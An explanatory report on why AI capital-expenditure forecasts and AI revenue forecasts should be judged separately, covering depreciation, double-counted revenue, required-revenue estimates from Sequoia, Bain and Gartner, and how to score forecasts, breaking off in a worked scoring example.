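# Judging AI capital expenditure forecasts and AI revenue forecasts separately, and testing each against outcomes

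## What are AI capital expenditure and AI revenue, and how are they connected?

AI capital expenditure, or capex, is the money companies spend on long-lasting assets for artificial intelligence: data centres (large buildings full of computers), the chips inside them, and the equipment that powers and cools them. AI revenue is the money customers pay for AI products and services, such as a chatbot subscription or metered access to a model. Often one company buys the chips and another collects the customer's payment. The hyperscalers, which are the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), do most of the building. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop leading models and sell access to them, mostly using computers they rent.

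AI capital expenditure (capex) and AI revenue have both grown fast. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) put the capex of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. Their quarterly spending had grown sevenfold since the end of 2022. The figure covers all their investment, not only AI. Anthropic recorded revenue of about $17 billion in the same quarter, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. A forecast of "the AI economy" may be a forecast of either capex or revenue.

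### How the accounts treat a data centre

A company that buys equipment records the purchase in two financial statements. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) gives the standard definitions. The cash flow statement lists the money that came in and went out during a period, and it shows a new machine at its full price when the company pays. The income statement, which shows profit, lists what the company earned and what it cost to earn it. It spreads the machine's price over the years of use. Each year's share is called depreciation, and the number of years is the machine's useful life. Running costs, such as electricity, repairs and wages, reduce profit in the year they arise.

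Suppose a company pays $10 billion for a data centre with a useful life of five years. From the following year it sells the computing power for $4 billion a year and pays $1 billion a year in running costs. Leaving out tax and interest, the accounts look like this, in billions of dollars:

| | Year 0 | Each of years 1 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cash flow statement** | | | |
| Cash from customers | 0 | +4 | +20 |
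| Running costs | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Capex | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Change in cash | −10 | +3 | +5 |
| **Profit account** | | | |
| Revenue | 0 | +4 | +20 |
| Running costs | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Depreciation | 0 | −2 | −10 |
| Profit | 0 | +1 | +5 |

The two accounts give the same total over the investment's whole life but differ considerably along the way. In year 0 the company has spent $10 billion and its profit has not changed. By the end of year 3 it has reported $3 billion of profit but is still $1 billion short of recovering what it spent.

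Profit depends on useful life, which is an estimate. If the managers assume ten years instead of five, yearly depreciation falls to $1 billion and yearly profit doubles to $2 billion, while the cash stays the same. If the equipment then wears out after five years, the company has to take the remaining $5 billion as a loss. Useful lives also vary within a data centre. Amazon gives more than 30 years for its data centres and five to six years for chips, servers and networking gear, so the example above is closer to the chips than to the building. Most of the money goes on chips, at least at Microsoft. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported $41 billion of capex for the quarter, about two thirds of it on short-lived assets, chiefly processors. The $41 billion includes some leases, and cash payments for property and equipment were $35.8 billion. Companies differ in what they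 count as capex.

The same gap between cash and profit exists across the industry. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, found that the cash Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle generate from their operations grew by about 23% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their capex grew by about 70% a year. All five were still profitable because they had not yet recorded most of the depreciation on that capex.

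Under the IFRS Foundation's international standard, a company recognises revenue when, or as, it delivers what it promised. If a customer pays $20 billion in advance for computing delivered evenly over five years, the company recognises $4 billion of revenue each year and none when the customer pays.

AI labs more often quote run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, which is the sales of a recent short period scaled up to a full year. If a lab's monthly sales climb steadily from $100 million in January to $400 million in December, it has recognised $3 billion in revenue for the year, but its December run rate is $4.8 billion. The difference is large for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Sacra estimated Anthropic's run rate at $80 billion at the end of October 2026, when the company had recognised $33.2 billion over the first nine months of the year. Run rate is also not a standard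 measure. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's $47 billion in May with OpenAI's figure of over $40 billion, and cautioned that the two companies may not calculate run rate the same way.

### One dollar, counted several times

*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) divides the industry into three layers. Cloud companies supply the infrastructure, labs develop the models, and businesses use AI in applications. Chip makers are below all three layers.

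Suppose a law firm pays $1.00 for software that checks contracts. The software maker has no model of its own, so it pays a lab, say, 50 cents of that dollar. The lab rents its computers and pays about half of what it receives, 25 cents, to a cloud company. The cloud company needs perhaps 15 of those 25 cents to recover what it paid a chip maker such as Nvidia. The share that the lab spends on computing is realistic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing, some of it to develop new models (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic's main computing suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it added SpaceX in 2026.

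Each company records its receipts as revenue, quite properly. Added together they make $1.90, though the only outside customer in the story paid $1.00.

The software maker and the lab pay as they go, and these payments are running costs. The cloud company, however, bought its chips before the law firm signed up, and that purchase was capex. For example, SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips that Anthropic rents from it. SpaceX's capex was Nvidia's revenue, and SpaceX now has to earn the money back in rent. Klein traces most of the six companies' extra spending to a handful of suppliers: Nvidia, Broadcom, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and the memory makers Micron, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. A record quarter at Nvidia is therefore good evidence about capex but much weaker evidence about what law firms are paying, because the chips have not yet done the work that law firms would pay for.

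*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) shows how much the double counting matters. It tries to add up the disclosed run rates of AI vendors around the world. The plain sum was about $386 billion. Removing the chip makers, whose customers are largely the cloud companies already on the list, left about $131 billion. Dubach then looked for sales counted by both a cloud company and a lab. Roughly $11 billion of Microsoft's $37 billion AI run rate was also included in OpenAI's figure, and roughly $7 billion of Amazon's $15 billion in Anthropic's. After these and some smaller adjustments, the total was about $123 billion, less than a third of the original sum. The exact result depends on Dubach's assumptions about who is reselling what to whom (the question of gross and net revenue), but removing the chip makers accounts for most of the drop and is the least controversial step.

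The chain is also more complicated than the example of the law firm's dollar suggests. Forlini points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic has begun to equip its own data centres, which will give it large capex. Companies also use some computing themselves instead of selling it to customers as an AI product. Of Klein's six companies, only Amazon and Oracle concentrate on selling their capacity to others, while Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX also build for their own AI work. If Meta's chips improve its advertising, the benefit appears in its advertising revenue.

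### From commitment to revenue

An AI data centre project follows a fairly fixed order. A company commits to the capacity, builders put up the data centre, the owner pays for the building and then for the chips, engineers switch the machines on, someone uses them, and customers pay for the result. These steps overlap because a large site opens one building at a time.

The site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, is unusually well documented. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date the site's progress, and Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* adds the date the first walls went up.

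| Stage at Abilene | Date | Months from start | Estimated cost of working capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | May 2024 | 0 | |
| First two buildings start to rise | September 2024 | 4 | |
| First racks of chips arrive | June 2025 | 13 | |
| First building fully working | September 2025 | 16 | $3.9 billion |
| Four of eight buildings working | May 2026 (estimate) | 24 | $15.6 billion |
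| Six of eight delivered | September 2026 | 27 | $23.4 billion |
| All eight working | November 2026 (estimate) | 29 | $31.2 billion |

Cleanview had measured no faster start than Abilene's. Across the sites that Epoch AI tracked when it opened its data centre database, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large power station, ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out a building takes 150 days from the completion of the roof until the building is working.

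Companies can commit to capacity long before construction starts. Anthropic has signed up for $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, according to Forlini. Commitments can also change after construction has begun. OpenAI planned to expand the Abilene site but then moved that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), and Microsoft took up a neighbouring site with the same builder.

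A new data center does not bring in revenue for every company involved as soon as it is switched on. Oracle can charge OpenAI once it hands a building over, but OpenAI earns nothing from the building until its own customers pay for something that runs there. Training, the computing that produces a model, brings in money only later, when people pay to use the model. 龙 reported in *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese-language account of Oracle's September 2026 call with analysts, that OpenAI had trained its model GPT-6 Astra at Abilene. A data center can also stop running after it opens. Cleanview found that Abilene went offline for days at a time during the first winter because of trouble with its power and cooling equipment.

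Amazon says it usually spends cash 6 to 24 months before it bills customers, depending on the component, and it expects to earn the return on much of its 2026 cloud capex in 2027 and 2028. Comparing capex and revenue from the same year therefore means comparing the cost of future capacity with sales from older capacity.

### The kinds of forecast

Guidance is a company's published statement of what it expects to spend or earn. It is based on information outsiders cannot fully see, such as signed orders, building schedules and contracts under negotiation. In September 2026, 龙 reported, Oracle gave guidance for both capex and revenue, expecting capex of $90 billion to $95 billion for the fiscal year and revenue of at least $90 billion. Companies hedge their guidance. Microsoft's earnings calls, for example, open with a reminder that such statements depend on "current expectations and assumptions"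 and that the company has no duty to update them.

A consensus forecast is the average of the forecasts that financial analysts publish. Analysts build their own models of a company, but the company's guidance is one of the main inputs, so the consensus is not really independent of the company.

Trend extrapolation extends past figures according to a rule. In *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, Epoch AI extended growth of about 70% a year to project a combined $770 billion of capex in 2026 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Company statements and analysts' projections at the time pointed to slower growth. The extrapolation accounts for orders, power supply and customers only through their effect on past figures.

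An expert survey asks economists, AI researchers or experienced forecasters for a number or a probability, and usually reports the median. The result depends on what the respondents know and how hard they thought about the question. Surveys of buyers look similar but measure current spending. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, asked 495 American decision-makers about their companies' AI purchases and estimated such purchases at $37 billion for 2025. Dubach examines this figure at length.

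Long-range scenarios project capex or revenue five or ten years ahead from assumptions about what models will be able to do, how fast businesses will adopt them and what computing will cost. Order books do not extend that far, so the projections depend almost entirely on these assumptions.

### A decision and a market outcome

A company largely decides its own capex for the coming year. Its managers set the budget, and by the time they announce it they have ordered many of the chips and started many of the buildings. Component prices can still rise, as Microsoft mentioned about its $41 billion quarter, and deliveries can slip. In April 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *Changelog* moved the expected opening of Abilene's last two buildings from July to November. Such problems shift spending by months or change it by some percentage, but they seldom overturn the plan.

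An AI company's revenue depends on its customers and competitors. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, describes AI infrastructure as a fixed cost, while revenue depends on how many tokens (the small units of text that models process) customers buy and at what price. Anthropic must pay for much of its computing whatever its customers do, but many of those customers can cut their usage or leave at little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of September 2026, its contracts with customers guaranteed $13.8 billion of future revenue, by Sacra's account, against commitments of about $895 billion for computing and leases. Most of those commitments fall due years from now, but the $69.8 billion due within twelve months is already five times the guaranteed revenue. Competitors' prices can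 also affect revenue. Anthropic estimated that its own price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI has been cutting prices aggressively.

Long contracts make some revenue more predictable. Microsoft had $678 billion of contracted business in July 2026 and expected about 30% of it, roughly $200 billion, to become revenue within a year. Amazon similarly defends its 2026 capex of about $200 billion by citing customer commitments, including more than $100 billion from OpenAI. These commitments reduce Amazon's risk, but some uncertainty remains about whether OpenAI can sell enough to its own customers to meet its commitment.

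Scarce capacity ties AI revenue more closely to capital expenditure. Amazon reports that it sells new capacity as fast as it can install it and still cannot meet all demand. While that lasts, a construction delay also delays revenue, so a forecaster who predicts the construction schedule correctly has much of what they need to predict next year's cloud revenue.

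## What goes wrong when a spending forecast is read as a revenue forecast?

A forecast of AI capex can be used to work out how much revenue the owners of data centres must earn from them to avoid a loss. This required revenue is not a forecast, and the owners may earn more or less. Writers on AI often confuse the revenue that companies need with the revenue that they are likely to get.

### Calculating required revenue

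Each year the owner of a data centre must recover part of the purchase price, pay the running costs and earn a return for the people who supplied the money. The yearly part of the price is the capex divided by the useful life. The return is the capital invested multiplied by the cost of capital, which is the yearly percentage that lenders and shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk. So the owner needs:

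yearly revenue ≥ (capex ÷ useful life) + running costs + (cost of capital × invested capital)

Suppose the capex is $100 billion, the running costs are $20 billion a year and investors want 10%. In billions of dollars:

| Useful life | Recovery of the price | Running costs | Return | Required revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 16.7 | 20 | 10 | 46.7 |
| 5 years | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
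| 3 years | 33.3 | 20 | 10 | 63.3 |

If the equipment lasts three years instead of five, the owner needs 27% more revenue each year.

The formula is slightly too strict because it applies the return to the full $100 billion every year, although the owner gradually gets some of that money back. A fixed yearly payment that repays the money with 10% interest, as a mortgage does, comes to $26.4 billion over five years or $40.2 billion over three. Adding the running costs gives about $46 billion and $60 billion. The formula therefore overstates the yearly total by $3 billion to $4 billion, much less than the difference between a five-year and a three-year useful life.

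The $50 billion is the revenue that the data centre's owner must receive. If the owner rents the computers to an AI lab that, like Anthropic, spends about half its revenue on computing, the lab has to sell about $100 billion of AI services for the owner to get $50 billion. Two revenue figures for the same chips can therefore differ by a factor of two and both be correct, because one is the owner's revenue and the other is the lab's.

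### How long chips and models keep their value

A company's accounts depreciate an asset over an estimated life, but whether the investment pays off depends on economic depreciation, the rate at which the asset loses its power to earn. A chip can work perfectly and still earn less each year because newer chips do the same job more cheaply. Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, a June 2024 essay by the investor David Cahn, used this argument against the five-year view. Nvidia had announced the B100, a chip with 2.5 times the performance of the older H100 at a 25% higher price. A dollar spent on the new chip would buy twice as much computing, so an owner of H100s competing on price alone would have to charge half as much.

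Whether chip owners have to compete on price depends on how scarce computing is. As long as it is as scarce as Amazon reports, customers will still rent older chips. How long chips stay useful is unsettled. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes a public dispute between investors and the companies that depreciate their chips over five or six years, but it does not measure chip lives.

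AI models lose value very fast. Zhang and colleagues collected weekly sales data for model versions from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing a line of code. The typical frontier version, meaning one among the most capable tenth of those on sale when it appeared, lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

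A falling share does not always mean falling revenue. The market on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, and the median frontier version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than before. But OpenRouter's revenue has grown faster than that of the largest developers. At the developers' own growth rates, the drop would be 67% to 78%. OpenRouter's customers also switch models more easily than a bank that has spent months testing one. Even with these allowances, a lab that spread a model's cost over the five-year life of the chips that trained it would badly understate the revenue it needs, because developers stopped serving a version after a median of sixteen months.

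Some of the spending on a model keeps its value longer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the know-how a developer carries into its next models loses roughly 40% to 50% of its value a year. No developer discloses how its spending is split between this know-how and work on a single version, so outsiders cannot calculate one useful life for a lab's research. The practical course is to treat model development as a recurring annual cost.

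### Sequoia, Bain and Gartner

Several firms have published calculations of required revenue. Cahn made an early one for the investment firm Sequoia Capital in *AI's $200B Question* (September 2023) and updated it in the 2024 essay. The consultancy Bain published estimates in *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) and *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026). The research firm Gartner published its own in October 2026.

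Each calculation starts from an input, usually a spending figure, and adds assumptions to derive a condition. Some authors also make predictions, and only these can be proved wrong in the ordinary sense by a later outcome.

| Calculation | Input | Assumptions | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, 2023 | Nvidia chip sales of $50 billion a year | Energy costs as much as the chips; end users keep a 50% margin | $200 billion over the life of each year's chips | A glut of computing |
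| Sequoia Capital, 2024 | Nvidia's forecast sales, $150 billion a year by implication | Chips are half of total cost; the same 50% margin | $600 billion | One "final surge" in demand for Nvidia's chips |
| Bain, 2025 | Data centre capex of $500 billion a year | Revenue must be four times capex | $2 trillion a year by 2030 | None for AI revenue |
| Quinn for Bain, 2026 | AI infrastructure spending of $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | Revenue again four times spending | $6 trillion a year by 2031 | Existing applications could bring $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year |
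| Gartner, October 2026 | Announced capex, about $7 trillion through 2030 | Financing costs and a 12% return on capital | $8.5 trillion in total through 2030 | At most $3.6 trillion in total through 2030 |

Cahn's method, the simplest, doubles Nvidia's sales to cover the other costs of a data centre, then doubles the result so that the businesses using the chips can make a profit. The 2023 version left out any profit for the cloud companies in between, so the true requirement was higher. Cahn compared the requirement with mostly invented revenues, such as $10 billion each for Meta and Apple, and called them "dummy assumptions". Those revenues came to about $70 billion, leaving a gap of more than $125 billion.

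*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) puts Nvidia's data centre revenue at $75.2 billion for a single quarter reported in 2026. That is about $300 billion a year, twice the figure Cahn started from in the 2024 essay, and his two doublings would now give $1.2 trillion. Spending therefore kept growing after the "final surge". OpenAI's revenue also grew, from the $3.4 billion a year cited in the 2024 essay to a run rate of more than $40 billion by 2026. These figures do not refute the $600 billion condition, because many of the chips that companies bought in 2024 are still in use and generating revenue.

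Bain started from demand for computing rather than chip sales. It expected the world's AI data centres to need 200 gigawatts of power by 2030, half of it in the United States, and estimated that meeting this demand would cost $500 billion a year. Based on what cloud companies have been able to sustain in the past, it concluded that this much capex corresponds to $2 trillion of yearly revenue. This four-to-one ratio replaces the formula above. It combines assumptions about useful life, running costs and return without listing them separately, so a reader cannot change one to see how it affects the revenue figure.

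Bain's $500 billion spending forecast for 2030 is already out of date. Goldman Sachs's baseline puts worldwide AI capex at $765 billion in 2026, four years earlier. Cooter (2026) reported in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* that Bain had tripled its spending figure to $1.5 trillion in its 2026 estimate. The required revenue also tripled, to $6 trillion. Quinn's title attaches the $6 trillion to the "buildout", but that figure is the yearly revenue needed to pay for the buildout, and the spending itself is a quarter of it.

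Unlike the others, Gartner's calculation compares the required revenue with a revenue forecast, and both figures cover the owners of AI data centres through 2030. The forecast falls $4.9 trillion short. Gartner also forecasts that if AI providers keep spending at their present pace, more than $3.5 trillion of assets could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030. Impairment is a loss that a company records when an asset is worth less than its accounts show. If the companies cut their spending in 2028, the impairment forecast will no longer apply and should not count as a failure.

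A total that stops in 2030 leaves out any revenue that equipment bought by then will earn later. *AI Infrastructure Faces $3.5T Impairment by 2030* (Hart, 2026) gives a spending figure of $7 trillion. Suppose companies spend that evenly over 2026 to 2030, on equipment that lasts five years. By the end of 2030 they will have used up $4.2 trillion of its value, and the other $2.8 trillion will be in equipment that can still earn money in the 2030s. If Gartner's $8.5 trillion counts all the capex, a good part of the shortfall is revenue that is not yet due. If it counts only the depreciation through 2030, the shortfall is a true loss. A 2030 revenue total close to $3.6 trillion would confirm Gartner's prediction in either case, but would not show whether the investment had failed.

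Spending forecasts also change quickly. Gartner raised its forecast of 2030 spending on data centre systems by 58% in one quarterly update, to $2.16 trillion, according to Software Strategies Blog. When such a forecast rises, so does the revenue required to justify the spending, even if nobody has learned anything new about customers.

### The revenue that would justify a lab's share price

Investors who buy shares in an AI lab also need it to earn a certain amount. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculates how much revenue the labs would need in ten years' time to justify the valuations investors agreed to, which were $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May.

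The calculation discounts future money to its value today. At a discount rate of 15%, $1.15 next year is worth $1 now. In Peterson's main case, a lab loses cash at first but by year ten keeps 25 cents of every dollar of revenue as cash, and that cash then grows by 2% a year for ever. To justify the price investors paid, OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten, which would leave it about $330 billion in cash. All the cash after that year would be worth about $2.6 trillion in year ten, or $640 billion today. That is three quarters of the price, and cash from the first ten years makes up the rest. Anthropic would need $1.47 trillion of revenue, for a combined $2.79 trillion.

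Peterson then lowers the discount rate to 10% and lets the labs keep 40 cents of each dollar, which reduces the combined requirement to $733 billion. The two cases differ only in the return that investors demand and the labs' costs, not in anything about the customers. At the higher valuations under discussion in the autumn of 2026, $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, the requirement would be $5.37 trillion in the first case and $1.41 trillion in the second.

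Peterson states that the growth rates behind these figures are not forecasts. But a footnote cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. That is a forecast, and anyone can compare it with the company's accounts in early 2029.

The revenue a lab needs should not be added to the revenue needed by the data centres it rents, because the same customer's dollar can count towards both.

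### Required revenue quoted as expected revenue

Bain's 2025 estimate considered how much of the $2 trillion could come from two existing sources of money. Companies could move everything they spend on computers in their own buildings to the cloud, and they could reinvest the money that AI saves their sales, marketing, customer support and research departments. Together these would supply $1.2 trillion, leaving $800 billion uncovered. Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) reported that the revenue of AI companies "is likely to fall $800 billion short", which Bain had not forecast.

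The $1.2 trillion is a thought experiment. Few companies will move their whole computing budget to the cloud by 2030, and customers may find money that Bain did not include. AI revenue of $600 billion or $3 trillion in 2030 would not show that Bain was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Bain's 2026 figures went through a similar change. Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031* correctly states in its text that existing applications *could* deliver $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year. In its summary for search engines, the magazine changed this to "today's $1.2–$1.8 trillion in AI revenue". Dubach's total for AI vendors was about $123 billion. A reader who saw only the summary would believe that the industry already had at least a fifth of the revenue it needs, when the true share is closer to a fiftieth.

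Cooter calls Bain's estimate "a similar forecast" to Gartner's. Their conclusions point the same way, but only Gartner forecast how much data centre owners will receive.

### Spending taken as proof of demand

In the 2023 Sequoia essay, Cahn made this error by writing that Nvidia's results had given investors "empirical evidence that AI can generate billions of dollars of net new revenue". The revenue was Nvidia's, and it came from companies that were building capacity. A few lines later, Cahn warned against the same error by asking, "Who is the customer's customer?"

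Spending forecasts are easy to mistake for revenue forecasts because market research counts sellers' income. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) puts the AI infrastructure market's 2025 revenue at $337 billion. This is income for the companies that sell chips, storage and networking equipment, but for their customers most of it is an investment still to be recovered. Gartner's widely reported forecast of $2.59 trillion of "AI spending" in 2026 can be misread in the same way. *Gartner sees AI spending hit USD $2.59 trillion in 2026* (Tarre, 2026) notes that most of that money comes from technology vendors and hyperscalers rather than from businesses that use AI. In its May announcement, Gartner (2026) said that "enterprises have yet to really flex their spending potential."

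The larger part of the $2.59 trillion of "AI spending" forecast for 2026 is cost that AI revenue has to cover. Someone who read the whole figure as customer payments would struggle to reconcile it with Gartner's October forecast, which puts data centre owners' AI revenue through 2030 at no more than $3.6 trillion. 2026 alone would seem to use up more than two thirds of that total.

Evidence about who uses AI also fits poorly with the idea that capex measures demand. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, had a language model score the annual reports of 510 large American companies for how deeply they used AI. In 2025, 21% of S&P 500 companies used it in production or more deeply. The researchers found no significant link between a company's AI adoption and its capex. Fewer than half a dozen firms accounted for the technology sector's well-known spending.

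This result needs care because a company that rents AI from a cloud provider has little reason to buy equipment, so its capex would stay flat however much AI it used. Annual reports are also only a rough guide to AI use, and the study counts companies rather than dollars. Still, it shows that capex can rise sharply because of a handful of builders while most large companies are still trying AI out.

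Goldman Sachs avoids this error by stating that its approach "does not attempt to forecast AI adoption or end-market demand". The bank starts from analysts' estimates of Nvidia's future sales, works out the buildings and power those chips would need, and forecasts capex of $765 billion in 2026, growing to $1.6 trillion a year.

### Weak revenue taken as a forecast that spending will stop

The opposite mistake is to infer from the revenue gap that companies will soon stop building. Cahn reasoned this way in a 2024 essay. Chips had become easy to get, customers were stockpiling them, and few AI products other than OpenAI's earned much. Cahn expected one last rush for the B100, then a fall in demand once the stockpiles were large enough. Instead, Nvidia's sales rose to twice the level on which the essay based its $600 billion figure.

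The essay's observations about revenue may all have been correct, but they were the wrong evidence for a spending forecast, because a company can keep investing for years in something that is not yet profitable. A hyperscaler can borrow or draw on profits from advertising, online shopping or older software. Cooter reports that Gartner considers the hyperscalers large enough to absorb the pressure but expects more than 80% of the neoclouds (smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to stop operating independently. The effect of a revenue shortage on spending can therefore vary widely between companies.

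Lee (2026), in *US CSP leaders keep capex growth as AI monetization deepens*, rightly asks separately whether AI investments can earn money and whether cloud companies will keep expanding their capex. In July 2026, Lee answered yes to both for Google, Microsoft and Meta, but the two answers could have differed. Weak revenue will presumably restrain spending eventually, but a forecaster who expects that has to say when and for which companies.

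### One year's capex set against the same year's revenue

Suppose every $100 billion of equipment brings in exactly the $50 billion a year that it needs under the formula, starting the year after the purchase. The owner doubles its capex twice and then stops buying. In billions of dollars:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 100 | 200 | 400 | 0 |
| Revenue | 0 | 50 | 150 | 350 |

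In year 3 the company spends $400 billion and takes in $150 billion, and in year 4 it spends nothing and takes in $350 billion. The investment is equally good in both years, since every machine earns its required revenue throughout. Comparing each year's spending with that year's revenue makes it look alarming in year 3 and wonderful in year 4, because the comparison mostly measures how fast capex is growing.

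Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year* presents a lifetime total as an annual figure. Cahn's method calculates the revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their whole lives. If the chips last five years, $600 billion works out at $120 billion a year. The headline was not true in 2024, but it would become true if Nvidia's customers kept buying at the same rate for five years. Five years' worth of chips would then be running at once, and each year's purchases would have to bring in $120 billion annually.

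Cahn's own gap has a related weakness. The 2023 essay subtracts about $70 billion of hypothetical yearly revenue from the $200 billion of lifetime revenue needed to pay for one year's chips. If that yearly revenue had been real and had lasted three years, it would have paid for those chips in full, but not for the chips bought in the following years. The gap is therefore meaningful only if the industry keeps buying at a steady rate, and AI companies have bought much more each year than the year before.

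### A correct ratio with both parts wrong

Analysts often combine the two forecasts into a ratio of capex to revenue. Suppose a forecaster expects $500 billion of capex and $100 billion of revenue, a ratio of five to one, and the actual figures are $750 billion and $150 billion. The forecast ratio is exactly right, even though capex and revenue are both 50% higher than forecast.

The ratio may not reassure the forecaster's clients. An electricity company that relied on the capex forecast has planned for too few data centres. A lender expected the builders to need $400 billion more than they took in, but they need $600 billion more. Errors like these can easily occur together, because a surge in demand for AI raises both spending and sales, and a ratio hides the part of the error that the two forecasts share.

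In both its 2025 and 2026 estimates, Bain put the revenue required at four times annual spending. The spending figure rose from $500 billion to $1.5 trillion between the two estimates, while the target year moved only from 2030 to 2031. Someone who followed only the ratio would have missed that increase.

### How much spending by informed companies can show

Despite the warning against reading demand from capex, an outsider should think strong demand more likely when well-informed managers all decide to build. These managers see their companies' order books, how heavily customers use their machines and how many customers they have to turn away. Their companies are risking their own money, and a company with as much contracted business as Microsoft has more than hoped-for demand to justify building.

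A company's decision to build is weaker evidence of strong demand the more likely its managers would have been to build even if they expected weak demand. Suppose an outsider considers strong and weak demand equally likely, and the company would build 90% of the time when its private information indicates strong demand and 30% of the time when it indicates weak demand. If the company builds, the outsider should raise the probability of strong demand from 50% to 75%. But if fear of losing customers to a rival would make the company build 70% of the time even when its information indicates weak demand, the outsider should raise the probability to only 56%.

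Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) quotes the firm's technology chairman, David Crawford, on an "arms race dynamic between nations and leading providers", which in Crawford's view makes both overbuilding and underbuilding harder to avoid. A company that builds too little may permanently lose its share of a growing market. If managers believe that is worse than having spare computers, they will build more than their best estimate of demand calls for.

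The findings of Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI labs are under even more pressure. Since newer versions from rivals take most of the revenue share that a model loses, a lab has to keep training new ones just to hold its position. Such spending can be perfectly rational for each lab and add little to what customers pay the labs as a group. (Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for society as a whole, the race produces too little investment rather than too much. That is a judgement about benefits to everyone, including customers, and it does not mean that the labs will get their money back.)

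Companies can also forecast the market correctly and still build too much in total. If customers will spend $100 billion and two cloud companies each expect to win 60% of it, together they will build enough capacity for $120 billion of sales. Each company knows its own orders but not how many of the customers it is pursuing will sign with the other.

Who places an order also matters. A bank that signs a long contract for AI services plans to use them itself, so its order is better evidence of what end customers will pay than an equally large order from an AI lab that still has to find customers.

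## How should a forecast be scored once the outcome is known?

Forecasts of capex and AI revenue can be scored the same way, by comparing each forecast with the figure reported later. The definitions have to be chosen before the outcome is known, because someone who chooses them afterwards can usually find some that make the forecast look right, or wrong.

### What to fix in advance

Suppose an analyst writes in December that "AI revenue will reach $50 billion next year", meaning the revenue of one AI lab. The lab then recognises $44 billion over the year and finishes it with a run rate of $70 billion. The forecast was too high for recognised revenue and too low for run rate, and the analyst can choose either measure because the forecast didn't specify one. To make a forecast scorable, the analyst has to specify the quantity, the companies and the period. A year alone can be ambiguous, because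 a company's financial year may end in June, so "2027" can cover different months for different companies.

*Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well AI systems do investment research. It checks each forecast against a published figure with the same metric, period and unit. One task shows how easy it is to use the wrong quantity. Microsoft divides its revenue into three segments and also reports a cloud figure that overlaps all three, so anyone who adds the cloud figure as a fourth segment counts some sales twice.

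The forecast also needs a named source for the outcome, such as the company's annual accounts, and a rule for revisions. Companies restate past figures, and outside estimates of a private lab's revenue can change a lot when the lab publishes accounts. A sensible default is to score against the first official figure for the full period and note any later revision beside it. If no official figure ever appears, the forecast stays unscored, because the forecaster's own estimate would not be an independent check.

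The last consideration is the date of the forecast, which determines what the forecaster could have known. A web page can keep its old date after someone has updated the text. When Jiang and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to use only information from before a set date but let it search the open web, 57% of its runs turned up later material. One search for pages from before 24 March returned Tesla's delivery figures from July. Anyone collecting old AI forecasts by web search can have the same problem, so it is safer to score an archived copy.

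### The size of the error

The rest of the procedure uses one invented example. In December of year 1, an analyst forecasts the year 2 capex of four named companies and the year 2 recognised revenue of one named AI lab. The four companies publish their capex. The lab has not published accounts yet, so the analyst relies on an outside estimate of its year 1 revenue, which turns out to be too low. All figures are in billions of dollars.

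| | Capex | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Year 1, as known in December | 150 | 25 |
| Year 1, as finally reported | 150 | 30 |
| Forecast for year 2 | 200 | 50 |
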